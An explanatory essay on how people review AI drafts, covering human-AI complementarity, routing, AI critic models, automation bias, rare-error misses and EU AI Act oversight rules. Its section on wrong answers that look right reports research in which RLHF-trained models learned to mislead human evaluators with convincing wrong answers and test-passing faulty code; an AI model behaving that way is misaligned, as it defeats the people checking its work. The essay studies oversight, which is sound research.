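Writing a note before opening each draft takes a doctor extra time on every message. A second AI system could do some of the checking instead, by reading the first system's draft and listing possible errors. For the patient with the sore knee, it might calculate the total acetaminophen dose, or find warfarin in the chart and point out the missing warning. It might also wrongly object to the advice to use ice. The doctor would then have to sort good suggestions from bad in the second system's output too, and both systems might have missed the same error.

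People build such combinations hoping for complementarity, which means that people and AI systems together are more accurate than either alone. This requires them to make mistakes on different items. Suppose a doctor and an AI system judge the same 100 claims and each get 10 wrong. Someone who always knew whom to believe could get all 100 right if the two never misjudged the same claim, but would gain nothing from consulting both if they misjudged the same 10. Choosing whose answer to use for each item is called routing.

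### When does a combination win?

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was more accurate. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone where people were more accurate than the AI, but 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate.

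Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out what a combination needs for decisions with two options. Assume that the final answer never departs from an answer on which the person and the AI system agree. The combination then beats both of them if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- When the final answer sides with the person against the AI system, the person is right more often than not.
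- When it sides with the AI system against the person, the AI system is right more often than not.

They applied this to seven sets of clinical decisions in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw AI advice and decided again. In three sets, the combination beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone. In the other four, the AI system was more accurate than the doctors, and doctors who overruled it were wrong more often than right. With knee scans, for example, doctors kept a correct diagnosis against wrong advice 202 times, but kept a wrong diagnosis against correct advice 238 times. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the simulated AI system.

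Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it. But their own counts suggest that doctors were willing enough to overrule the AI system and turned down too much good advice. In those four studies, doctors who were right at first kept their answer against wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time, while doctors who were wrong at first kept theirs against correct advice 59% to 84% of the time.

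### OpenAI's code critic

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of a second AI system as a reviewer. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on faults in short pieces of code by ChatGPT, and paid programmers to plant subtle bugs for it to find. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than paid human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece.

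The researchers also gave reviewers CriticGPT's comments as a starting point, as Tufano and colleagues later did with ChatGPT's reviews. Reviewers often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. Other programmers rated the reviews without knowing who had written them. The combined reviews covered the serious problems about as well as CriticGPT's alone, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Deleting comments at random would also have removed comments about real bugs, so the reviewers could probably tell many of the bad comments from the good ones.

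That is fairly encouraging evidence that people can sort real bugs from invented ones, but the comparison used code in which a person had already noticed a bug, so it left out the bugs that people tend to miss. The raters also came from the same pool as the reviewers, so the same invented bug could have fooled both and been counted as real.

CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT answers that one reviewer had rated flawless. When it flagged such an answer, reviewers who read its comment agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was substantial. Second reviewers working without CriticGPT marked down such answers as severely in only 6% of cases. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favour, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and a persuasive comment can lead a reviewer to mark down a good answer.

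CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a newer critic that reviewed papers for AAAI-26, a large AI conference. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people preferred its reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The critic also misread some equations and tables and struggled to judge which problems mattered most. Like the ICML and STOC pilots, the survey does not show whether people noticed which comments were wrong.

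### Where people and models differ

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of complementarity. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions. Some questions were about facts, while others resembled overseeing an AI system, such as deciding whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. The researchers took the most common answer among three people as the human answer. Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%.

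| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The figures for "both right" and "both wrong" are calculated from the published ones. If the mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 13% of the questions instead of 22%, so people and Sonnet tended to get the same questions wrong. But people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. Perfect routing, which picks the right answer whenever either party has it, would therefore have reached 78.0% accuracy.

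No real system could reach 78.0%, partly because some of the 12.7% must be lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss is right half the time when Sonnet is wrong. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, perfect routing between Sonnet and a coin would have reached about 83%. The people did much better than a coin overall, so their corrections were not all luck, but 78.0% is a poor guide to how much useful knowledge they added.

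Another model would have added less than people did. On the questions set aside for testing, perfect routing reached 79.1% between Sonnet and people, but 74.9% between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The two models were more likely to be wrong on the same questions than Sonnet and people were. Random guessing also makes mistakes look less related, which may exaggerate the human advantage. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a second AI will catch whatever the first one missed.

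People and Sonnet differed partly because people were more inclined to refuse tasks, whether or not the tasks were safe. On one set of household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people accepted. Part of what people contributed was therefore a lower threshold for refusing, rather than a better ability to tell safe tasks from unsafe ones.

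### Help that spreads the model's mistakes

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table compares people's accuracy with and without help. The last row is calculated from the other published figures.

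| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Questions the model got right | 76% → 84% | 78% → 89% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people with help were right much less often on the questions the model got wrong. With Sonnet's candidates, the share of questions on which people could have corrected Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%. Even always choosing correctly between the person's answer and Sonnet's would then have given only about 72% accuracy.

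These figures show how often people answered the question correctly, not how often they rejected a wrong answer they had seen. The researchers classed each question by the answer the model gave alone, which could differ from the advice on the screen. They also ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The effect of help varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness. Sonnet's candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on a set of factual questions, where the assistant could not search the web. People working alone recognised unsafe detailed robot plans 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for people given candidate answers and 84.9% for people given smaller questions. Accuracy on safe plans rose with help.

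Splitting up a question can also mislead people when every step looks reasonable. In one example, people had to name a Danish film director born 24 years after a certain singer and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini's final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct, but people saw only its intermediate steps. Three people each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each named a different wrong director.

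Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found a worse problem with a similar method in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They asked whether an AI system in a conversation was behaving deceptively, but their assistant, GPT-5-mini, split the question into parts about the conversation's topic, such as gardening. None of the parts asked about deception, and the method failed completely on these questions. Similarly, a doctor could complete every item on a second AI system's checklist about knee pain without anyone asking about warfarin.

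### Picking the right answer from a list

The candidate answers are the study's most direct test of sorting. Sometimes the candidate that Sonnet privately ranked first was wrong and another on the list was right. Among people who chose a listed candidate in these cases, only 11% chose the right one on questions about deception, and 16% did on questions about which of two chatbot replies was better.

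Both sets offered two answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. People could not see Sonnet's ranking or confidence, and the order was random, so they were not simply picking the first answer listed. The answer Sonnet favored may also have tempted them. Without help, people scored only 46% to 47% on the test questions in these two sets, so they had little knowledge with which to judge the answers.

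The wording of the reasons may also have revealed which answer Sonnet preferred. In one conversation, a chatbot gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. The correct verdict was "deceptive", and all three people who worked alone chose it. Sonnet wrote without hedging that the chatbot was being truthful when it argued for "not deceptive", but began its case for the right answer with "one could argue". Two of the three people who read these reasons chose the wrong answer. The researchers picked this example because the help had a large effect, so it is not typical.

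In another example, a trading program reported a purchase to its manager and mentioned the insider tip behind it. Three people working alone correctly judged the report not deceptive. Three others saw arguments for both verdicts, and all wrongly chose "deceptive", although none reported more than 50% confidence.

The result for chatbot replies deserves less weight than the result for deception. People were counted as right if they chose the reply that the original user had preferred, but they could not see the earlier conversation, which might have explained the preference.

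Xu and colleagues tested showing people a list of two candidate answers to each of 122 questions about which GPT-5-mini was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and 5.3 where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The researchers interpret this difference as overreliance, but the list did not make people less accurate where the model was wrong, so the evidence for harm is weaker than in the study by Shi and colleagues. The researchers did notice that people tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

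### Choosing whose answer to use

Routing could still recover some of the human corrections if there is a signal for when to trust the person. The usual signal is confidence. A simple rule uses the person's answer when the model's confidence falls below a cut-off, and the model's answer otherwise.

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, adjustment and type of human answer. Even with the routing rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. Routing sometimes helped slightly. Over all the test questions together, routing between Sonnet and unassisted people reached 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone.

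Confidence was a weak guide to which answers were right. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet was more confident in the right one about 73% of the time, and Gemini about 68%. Agreement among the three people was an even weaker guide, at 64%. After training, one routing rule chose Gemini every time, so it missed all 418 test questions that only the people answered correctly.

Xu and colleagues had similar trouble. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone to 69.3%, a gain far too small for their study to detect reliably. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On questions about deception, the model's confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance.

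A clinic that sent doctors only the drafts about which an AI system was unsure would likewise miss the confidently wrong ones.

### Evidence without a verdict

Routing worked better in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025). Online workers judged whether individual sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. A second AI system searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations and reached its own verdict. The workers' task was close to sorting, because each sentence came from a longer AI output, but the researchers had already chosen which sentence to check.

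The AI checker was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of unassisted workers. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, the workers were right about 71.3% and the checker about 60.5%. Using the workers' answers for those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose a confidence cut-off that worked especially well on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones would probably be somewhat smaller.

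They then varied how much of the checker's work people saw on the difficult sentences. Some workers saw only the search results and selected quotations. This evidence helped when the checker's verdict was right, raising accuracy to 79.3%, from 71.3% for workers without help. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference that could be chance.

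Other workers also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict. They were correct about 85% of the time when the checker was correct, but did reliably worse than unassisted workers when it was wrong. For the knee reply, this suggests that a second AI system should show the doctor the line in the chart that lists warfarin, without labeling the draft safe or unsafe. The study did not test that kind of message, and a chart is easier to search than the web.

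Routing reached 91.3% with majority votes from workers who saw the evidence. Some of that gain over 89.3% may have come from practice, because workers from earlier rounds could return. In a later round, the average unassisted worker was right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, and routing to unassisted workers reached 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing the full output with the verdict and confidence made workers less accurate. An aid that helps newcomers may therefore not help people who check AI text every day.

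### Arguments for both answers

An AI system can also write arguments for each possible answer, so that readers see the case against the answer it gave. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people. Each person answered four questions, with two possible answers each, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, and could question GPT-3.5 before giving a final answer. The researchers chose questions so that GPT-3.5's initial answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

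Those who read the arguments were right more often when the model was wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general, so they may have become more sceptical without becoming much better at spotting its mistakes. The researchers found the advantage in an exploratory analysis, which makes it less secure than a result they had predicted. Overall, participants with the arguments scored 73%, those without them scored 69%, and the model alone scored 75%. Jain and colleagues also showed workers two opposing AI arguments, which did not reliably help or harm them.

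Questioning the model helped some people. Each of the 192 participants had one case in which the model's initial answer was wrong, and 72 of them reached the right answer. For 20 of those 72, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. Another 40 drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or did both.

A second experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, report that 106 freelancers each judged 48 answers by GPT-4 on the same subjects. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. That half scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%.

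The research made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many thought the answer was supported if they found no evidence against it. One participant endorsed a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions suggested for the wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

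Outside evidence helped Jain's workers at first but did not help the freelancers, for two possible reasons. The freelancers had read the AI answer before they started searching, while Jain's workers could see the evidence without a verdict. The freelancers' topics were also much harder for a layperson, and a quotation about surgery is little help to someone who can't tell whether it applies. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which reason matters more.

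Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. On the experiment's factual questions, people who exchanged fewer messages with the model were right more often. That suggests a strategy of answering when they know the answer and otherwise accepting what the model says. People can do this form of routing in their heads, and it works as long as they know things the model does not. But it doesn't require them to find a mistake in an answer they couldn't have given themselves.

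## Does sorting get harder as outputs become more polished?

Many of the experiments described so far used older models. A newer model's draft tends to read more smoothly, contain fewer errors and run longer, and the errors that remain may be harder to see. In the knee reply, a better model might correct the acetaminophen interval to every six hours, which keeps the patient within the usual daily limit. But regular doses that high can strengthen the effect of warfarin, so a doctor who checked only the daily total would approve a risky dose.

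People call all four changes "polish", but they need not affect a reviewer in the same way.

### What a weaker filter costs

Suppose a reviewer checks a 20-item draft and corrects every error they catch. The table shows how many errors remain on average, using invented rates.

| | Older model | Much better model | Slightly better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items that are wrong | 10% | 2% | 6% |
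| Errors in the draft | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Errors that remain | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

The much better model makes the final text safer, even though the reviewer catches a much smaller share of the errors. The slightly better model improves the draft but makes the final text worse. The break-even error rate is 5%, because a reviewer who misses 80% of the errors instead of 40% needs a draft with half as many to end up with the same number in the final text. Below 4%, the new draft would be safer unchecked than the old draft was after review.

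Some real improvements are about this large. By OpenAI's figures, a reader who caught 60% of GPT-4o's errors would let through about 5.2 wrong claims per 100, while a reader who approved everything from gpt-5-thinking would let through 4.5. So the fact that readers catch a smaller share of a newer model's errors is not in itself a reason to prefer the older one. The risk is that reviewers become much less careful after a small improvement, and more errors get through as a result.

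### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people relax in this way. He hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international skills test, so he could score every decision. Some recruiters worked alone. Others saw yes-or-no recommendations from an AI system that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate their system was. The recruiters first had a practice period with feedback, and only the last 32 applications counted.

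The figures for the AI groups in the table come from adding the published differences to the average for recruiters without AI.

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters followed the 85% system more often than the 75% system and spent 10 to 11 seconds less on each application, which fits the idea that people relax with a better tool. But recruiters with the 85% system took about as long as those with no AI, so the difference in time came from the weaker system slowing people down. Recruiters with the weaker system did not open reliably more sections of the applications, so it's unclear what they did with the extra time.

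The 53% agreement rate is oddly low. A recruiter who ignored the 75% system and was right 72% of the time would have agreed with it in about 61% of cases, if the recruiter's mistakes were unrelated to the system's. Some recruiters may have gone against the weaker system because they distrusted it, rather than because they had checked it carefully.

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better system were less accurate. The gap in correct decisions was one percentage point, well within chance (p is about 0.5). It was borderline significant only on a score that also included recruiters' confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% system alone would have beaten both groups by about ten points. He also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the result for time. The experiment is decent evidence that people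 rely more on a better tool, but poor evidence that they make worse decisions with one.

Relying on a better tool can be sensible for the user. In Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, checking guarantees the right decision but takes effort, so people check only when an error is likely enough to justify the effort. Suppose a doctor checks an item only if it has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. The doctor will check everything from a model that errs 10% of the time, leaving no errors, but nothing from a model that errs 4% of the time, leaving all of them. The saved effort seems worth the errors to the doctor, but the patient bears the errors without saving any effort.

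Reviewers may also overestimate how much a model has improved, because they judge it only by the errors they catch. In the table of invented rates, the reviewer catches 6 errors per 100 items from the older model and 1.2 per 100 from the slightly better one. Errors seem five times rarer to the reviewer, but actual errors have fallen by only 40%.

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, gives a formula for how such impressions build up. If someone tells a reviewer that a tool has reliability r, and the reviewer then sees n answers of which m seem right, the reviewer's estimate becomes

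(kr + m) / (k + n)

where k is the number of observed answers that the initial statement is worth. Suppose a hospital tells doctors that a tool is right 90% of the time, and k is 20. After 100 items from the slightly better model, with 1.2 visible errors, the estimate is about 97%. The true figure is 94%. Trattner's theory assumes that people learn the right answer every time, which would prevent this mistake, but a doctor who approves a faulty draft often never finds out. The theory's predictions so far rest on simulations.

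### When errors become rare

A reviewer who has not relaxed may still miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, the hospital study that hid test cases among ordinary mammograms, found that radiologists missed 30% of the hidden cancers in daily work, where about 1% of cases had cancer, but 12% of the same cancers in a laboratory session where half did. All six radiologists in the laboratory found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work, so those seven were visible. The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, but radiologists presumably had at least as much reason to be careful in daily work, when they thought the patients were real.

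Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on searching for common and rare targets. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The increase in evidence needed was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Reviewers of AI drafts seldom get such feedback, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect on them. Small studies also found larger increases than big ones, which may mean that some studies with weak results were never published.

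A change in threshold alone can make a reviewer miss many more errors. A reviewer with a d' of 1.5 who catches 60% of errors will also wrongly flag about 11% of correct items. If this reviewer becomes readier to accept suggestions and catches 20% of errors, they will wrongly flag about 1% of correct items. Their ability to tell errors from correct items has not changed. Accepting more may even be a reasonable response to a better model, provided that a missed error does little harm.

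The frequency of each kind of error seems to matter, as well as the total number of errors. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may also have been less familiar with the rarest items. If this carries over to text, a reviewer could be alert to a tool's usual mistakes, such as wrong appointment dates, and miss a kind it makes once in a thousand sentences.

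Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In an experiment from *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, students looked for cancerous blood cells among healthy ones. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. A vote improves on individuals only if most of them tend to be right. A hospital could instead let any reviewer stop a draft, but it would then have to deal with everyone's false alarms.

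Habit may explain part of the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some experiments people got used to pressing the "absent" button and pressed it too soon. A doctor who has approved forty good drafts in a row might likewise press "send" too soon. But looking for a weapon in a picture of a suitcase is quite unlike reading a letter, so these experiments do not show how much rarity affects readers.

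### Wrong answers that look right

The experiment with teachers and altered AI scores showed that small errors are harder to catch than large ones. If newer models make fewer large errors, the errors that remain should be harder to catch on average, even if the models make no new kinds of error.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could make this worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to score well with the reward model. If people sometimes approve convincing but wrong answers, this training can reward sounding convincing.

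Wen and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long stories and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs. For the stories, they tried a reward model built for the task and a general one built from chatbot users' preferences. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests. Then 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Both groups judged each answer as a whole. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

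| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models were hardly any more accurate after training, but their mistakes had become less obvious. Before training, an argument about a story might defend one answer and end up supporting the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and backed wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations. Wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. One of them passed the student's tests but only 26.8% of the official tests, whereas the earlier model's attempt had failed the student's tests despite passing 58.3% of the official ones. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

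In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind this experiment. The code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to 86% to 88% of the questions, and the reward model never saw the stories. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it had ample opportunity to learn to sound right. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

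Chandna and colleagues repeated the story training with the general reward model, the full stories and a newer language model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. That pattern was also absent when they used the newer model with shortened stories, though accuracy stayed close to guessing. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so their results don't show whether the newer model's wrong answers were more convincing.

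The original experiment still shows that two sets of wrong answers to the same questions can differ greatly in how often they fool people. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces the more convincing wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that the risk is real but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

Later evidence on stronger models comes mostly from AI checkers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had 15 models check answers from 15 models of varying ability. The checkers were less likely to reject wrong answers when they came from stronger models. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while a strong model might overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from that mistake to a coherent but wrong answer. People probably find such answers harder to reject too, but the experiment did not test people.

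*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people and models detect flaws planted in an AI system's reasoning. Omissions were the hardest flaw for both to detect. If newer models learn to avoid contradictions and inventions faster than omissions, a larger share of their errors will be omissions.

### Smoother wording and longer text

There is little evidence on the effect of fluent wording alone. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people may take a polished style as a sign of reliability, but they report no test of this. Wen and colleagues cite work by Hosking and colleagues in which people approved assertive but flawed answers. An answer can be assertive without being fluent, though, so this is only indirect evidence about fluent wording.

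Fluent wording could also make errors easier to catch. The programs that fooled Wen's students were harder to read than the earlier ones, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. The students could not follow the code, so they relied on tests, which the programs passed. A clearly written letter, by contrast, would let a doctor find the dose faster. Researchers could test whether fluency helps or hurts by preparing a clumsy and a smooth version of one faulty draft, with the same claims in each, and comparing how often readers catch the errors.

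A longer output is riskier even if people read it just as well. If the much better model in the table wrote 60 items instead of 20, its draft would contain 1.2 errors and 0.96 would remain after review, as many as with the slightly better model. A doctor with five minutes for the draft would also have only 5 seconds per item instead of 15.

People may also catch a smaller share of the errors in a long text, but this is less certain. Wen and colleagues cite Kabir and colleagues as finding that people approve flawed answers that are wordy. But that study compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers from the programming site Stack Overflow, which differ in more than length. A fair test would add correct and relevant sentences to a faulty draft. It should also count the omissions that the longer version repairs, since the safest letter about the knee would be a little longer than the AI draft.

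### When fewer errors do more harm

The average number of remaining errors gives a wrong appointment date the same weight as a dangerous dose. Suppose one in 20 remaining errors is serious with the older model, and one in four with the much better model. The older model then leaves 4 serious errors per 100 drafts, while the better model leaves 8 despite leaving fewer than half as many errors in total.

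It is an open question whether the share of serious errors rises as models improve. In *Spotlight* (2025), people looking for faults in AI-generated videos detected severe ones more easily, which gives some reason for hope. But a severe fault in a video, such as a person vanishing halfway through, usually looks wrong. A wrong digit in a prescription can be the most dangerous error on the page and also the hardest to see.

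Errors can also do more harm when many outputs share them. If 1,000 programs contain the same security flaw because the same model wrote them, an attacker who finds it once can exploit them all. If the flaws were all different, the attacker would have to find each one separately, even though the average number per program would be the same. A better model could therefore leave fewer flaws and still expose more programs to a single attack, especially if many people switched to it from several different tools.

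Models often repeat their mistakes. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) reports tests in which models had to click on objects in images. On a second run, the same model repeated 64% to 83% of its errors. The researchers also tried flagging an item as a possible error whenever two answers disagreed. A second answer from the same model flagged 4 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors, while an answer from a different model flagged 14. Using a different model also flagged more items overall. When both methods flagged the same share of items, the different model caught 9 errors and the same model caught 6.

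One advantage of shared errors is that people can fix them together. Once one doctor notices that a tool ignores warfarin, the hospital can search every earlier draft for patients who take it. That works only if the doctor reports the problem instead of just correcting the letter.

### Can models flag their doubts, and can reviewers learn?

Better models might make up for weaker reviewing by marking the claims they probably got wrong. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that five older models, including GPT-4o, had some of this ability. When asked to reconsider their answers to questions with a definite right answer, they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. On a subjective task, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. Even on the questions with definite answers, the revisions hardly improved accuracy, because the models often replaced one wrong answer with another.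 A person who knew the subject might be able to correct more of the errors, given the same warnings.

Such warnings become less reliable as errors become rarer. Suppose a model flags half of its wrong items and 5% of its correct ones. Among 1,000 items with a 10% error rate, it flags 50 errors and 45 correct items, so about half the flags are right. At a 2% error rate, it flags 10 errors and 49 correct items, so about one flag in six is right. The flags are still useful, because only one in 50 items in the whole text is wrong. But the other 10 errors have no flag, so the drawback of highlighting applies here too.

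The other hope is that reviewers learn where a tool fails. Trattner cites research by Bahner and colleagues in which people who had experienced an aid's failures checked it more than people who had only heard about them. Dell'Acqua writes in his abstract that recruiters with the 75% system learned to work with it and improved. But their advantage over recruiters without AI was 3.3 percentage points in the first half of the scored applications and 3.1 in the second, so they don't seem to have learned much about the system in that time.

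Reviewers also have fewer errors to learn from when a model improves. Someone who catches 1.2 errors per 100 items needs to review more than 800 items to catch ten, and by then the company may have switched to a model that makes errors in other places. Knowledge of the subject stays useful longer than knowledge of a particular tool. A doctor who knows how warfarin interacts with painkillers can check a draft from any model for that interaction.

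A hospital or company could also keep reviewers alert by planting known errors in the material they check. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* reports a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, where workers received feedback on test images mixed in with the real ones. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the test images contained one than when a fifth did. They improved partly because they became more willing to report cancer, so a hospital or company using this method would also need to count false alarms.

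### What a direct test would need

A direct test would give the same reviewers the same kinds of task with drafts from successive models, using the errors those models make naturally. Researchers could collect several hundred patient messages and have models from 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 answer each one. Experts with plenty of time and access to the charts would mark every error and omission and rate its severity. Each doctor would edit a random selection of the drafts, seeing each message only once. The researchers would count the errors and omissions that remained and the correct statements that the doctors removed.

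Such a test would show whether newer drafts end up safer, but not why. To separate the causes, the researchers could rewrite an older draft in a newer model's style while keeping its errors, or lengthen a short draft with correct items. Testing the effect of rarer errors would take longer, because people adjust to a tool over time. Doctors would have to use drafts from one model for weeks before switching to another, and some should start with the newest model so that practice doesn't distort the comparison.

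Studies of better models have to be larger because those models make fewer errors. To observe 200 errors in drafts of 20 items, researchers need about 100 drafts at an error rate of 10% and about 500 at 2%. They would need many more to observe 200 serious errors.

The experts will also miss some of the subtler errors, which would make the newest model look safer than it is. The researchers could estimate the share missed by planting equally subtle errors and counting how many the experts find.

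## What do rules ask of reviewers, and which checks need no reader?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but the EU has not yet settled how to test that oversight. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. Most coding assistants probably aren't, and the tool that drafted the knee reply would probably count only if regulators treated it as a medical device.

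### What the AI Act requires

Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override it, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

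Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

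Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They worry that developers will satisfy it with a notice telling users that automation bias exists. Such a notice is unlikely to be enough. The pilots in the engine-fire simulation knew that one warning message did not prove a fire, and nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice shouldn't satisfy the law, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But Article 14 puts the duty on the developer, while the hospital or company that uses the system controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload.

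Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a developer could comply with the rule by designing a system that expresses doubt about its own output, so that reviewers correct too much rather than too little. If the system expressed the same doubt about everything, it would act like a general warning, making reviewers stricter without helping them find the errors.

### Reading is easier to document than catching errors

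A doctor can easily show that they opened a draft at 14:02 and approved it at 14:05. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could use such time stamps to look for lapses of attention. Approving a long letter after three seconds would be good evidence that nobody read it, but spending three minutes on it would not show that the doctor noticed a wrong dose. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, distinguishes ceremonial review (formal sign-off) from substantive review (questioning the evidence and reasoning), but both can leave the same entry in a log.

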